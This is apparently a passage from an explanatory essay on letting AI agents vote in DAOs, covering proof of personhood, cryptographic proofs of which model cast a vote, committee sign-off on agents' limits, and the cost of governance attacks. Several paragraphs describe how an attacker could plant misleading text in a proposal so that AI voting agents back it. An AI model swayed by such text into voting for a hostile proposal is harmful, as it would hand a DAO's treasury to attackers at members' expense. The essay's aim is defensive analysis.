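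Proof of personhood is a credential that shows its holder is a distinct human. It would stop one person from pretending to be many, which matters most in a DAO that gives each person one vote and less in token voting, where splitting tokens between accounts adds no voting power. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* argues for returning the vote to people and protecting it with cryptography. But a person may still cast a vote that copies a model's advice.

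Cryptography can also prove which model produced a vote. Xia and colleagues cite a system that proves the output of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. They consider this too slow for most agents, but it would be fast enough for a vote that lasts days. The proof wouldn't show that the model had judged the proposal well or that nobody had planted misleading text in the proposal.

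Human confirmation is the most practical of these remedies because it doesn't depend on identifying AI voters. The permission contract could reject any increase in an agent's limits unless, say, five of nine elected committee members signed it during the timelock. The committee couldn't raise the limits alone, though it could block a useful increase. Its members might still sign whatever a model recommended, and no contract could detect that.

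### The case for AI voters

Supporters can reply that few people set the rules now because turnout is so low, and that members may be better off with an imperfect agent than with no vote. For example, an agent could have read the proposal that emptied BonkDAO's treasury and warned the members.

AI voters could also make an attack more expensive. In the earlier example, an attacker bought 4 million votes and lost \$1 million reselling them. If members' agents cast 10 million votes against the proposal, the attacker would need more than 10 million votes and would lose over \$2.5 million at the same rate. That is still much less than the \$20 million treasury, but buying that many tokens would take longer and be easier to notice.

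But if the attacker can write a proposal that persuades the agents, those 10 million votes will help it pass, and the attacker might need to buy only enough tokens to submit it. So the case for AI voters depends on how often they reject hostile proposals written to persuade them. Capponi and colleagues didn't measure this, and Xia and colleagues found no study that compares AI and human governance decisions under attack.

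Convenience may also lead members to delegate too much. Xia and colleagues cite experiments in which people could vote or pass their votes to someone better informed. Participants delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and the groups did worse than if everyone had voted. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) recommends that an agent notify its owner of each vote, give reasons and accept corrections. This would help owners who read the notices, but many people would use an agent because they don't have time to read.

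Until researchers have tested AI voters against hostile proposals, a DAO could count registered agents' votes against proposals to widen agents' permissions, but not their votes in favor. With a standard governor, the votes against couldn't help a proposal reach its quorum. An attacker who fooled the registered agents could stop them from objecting, but couldn't use their votes to raise another agent's spending cap.
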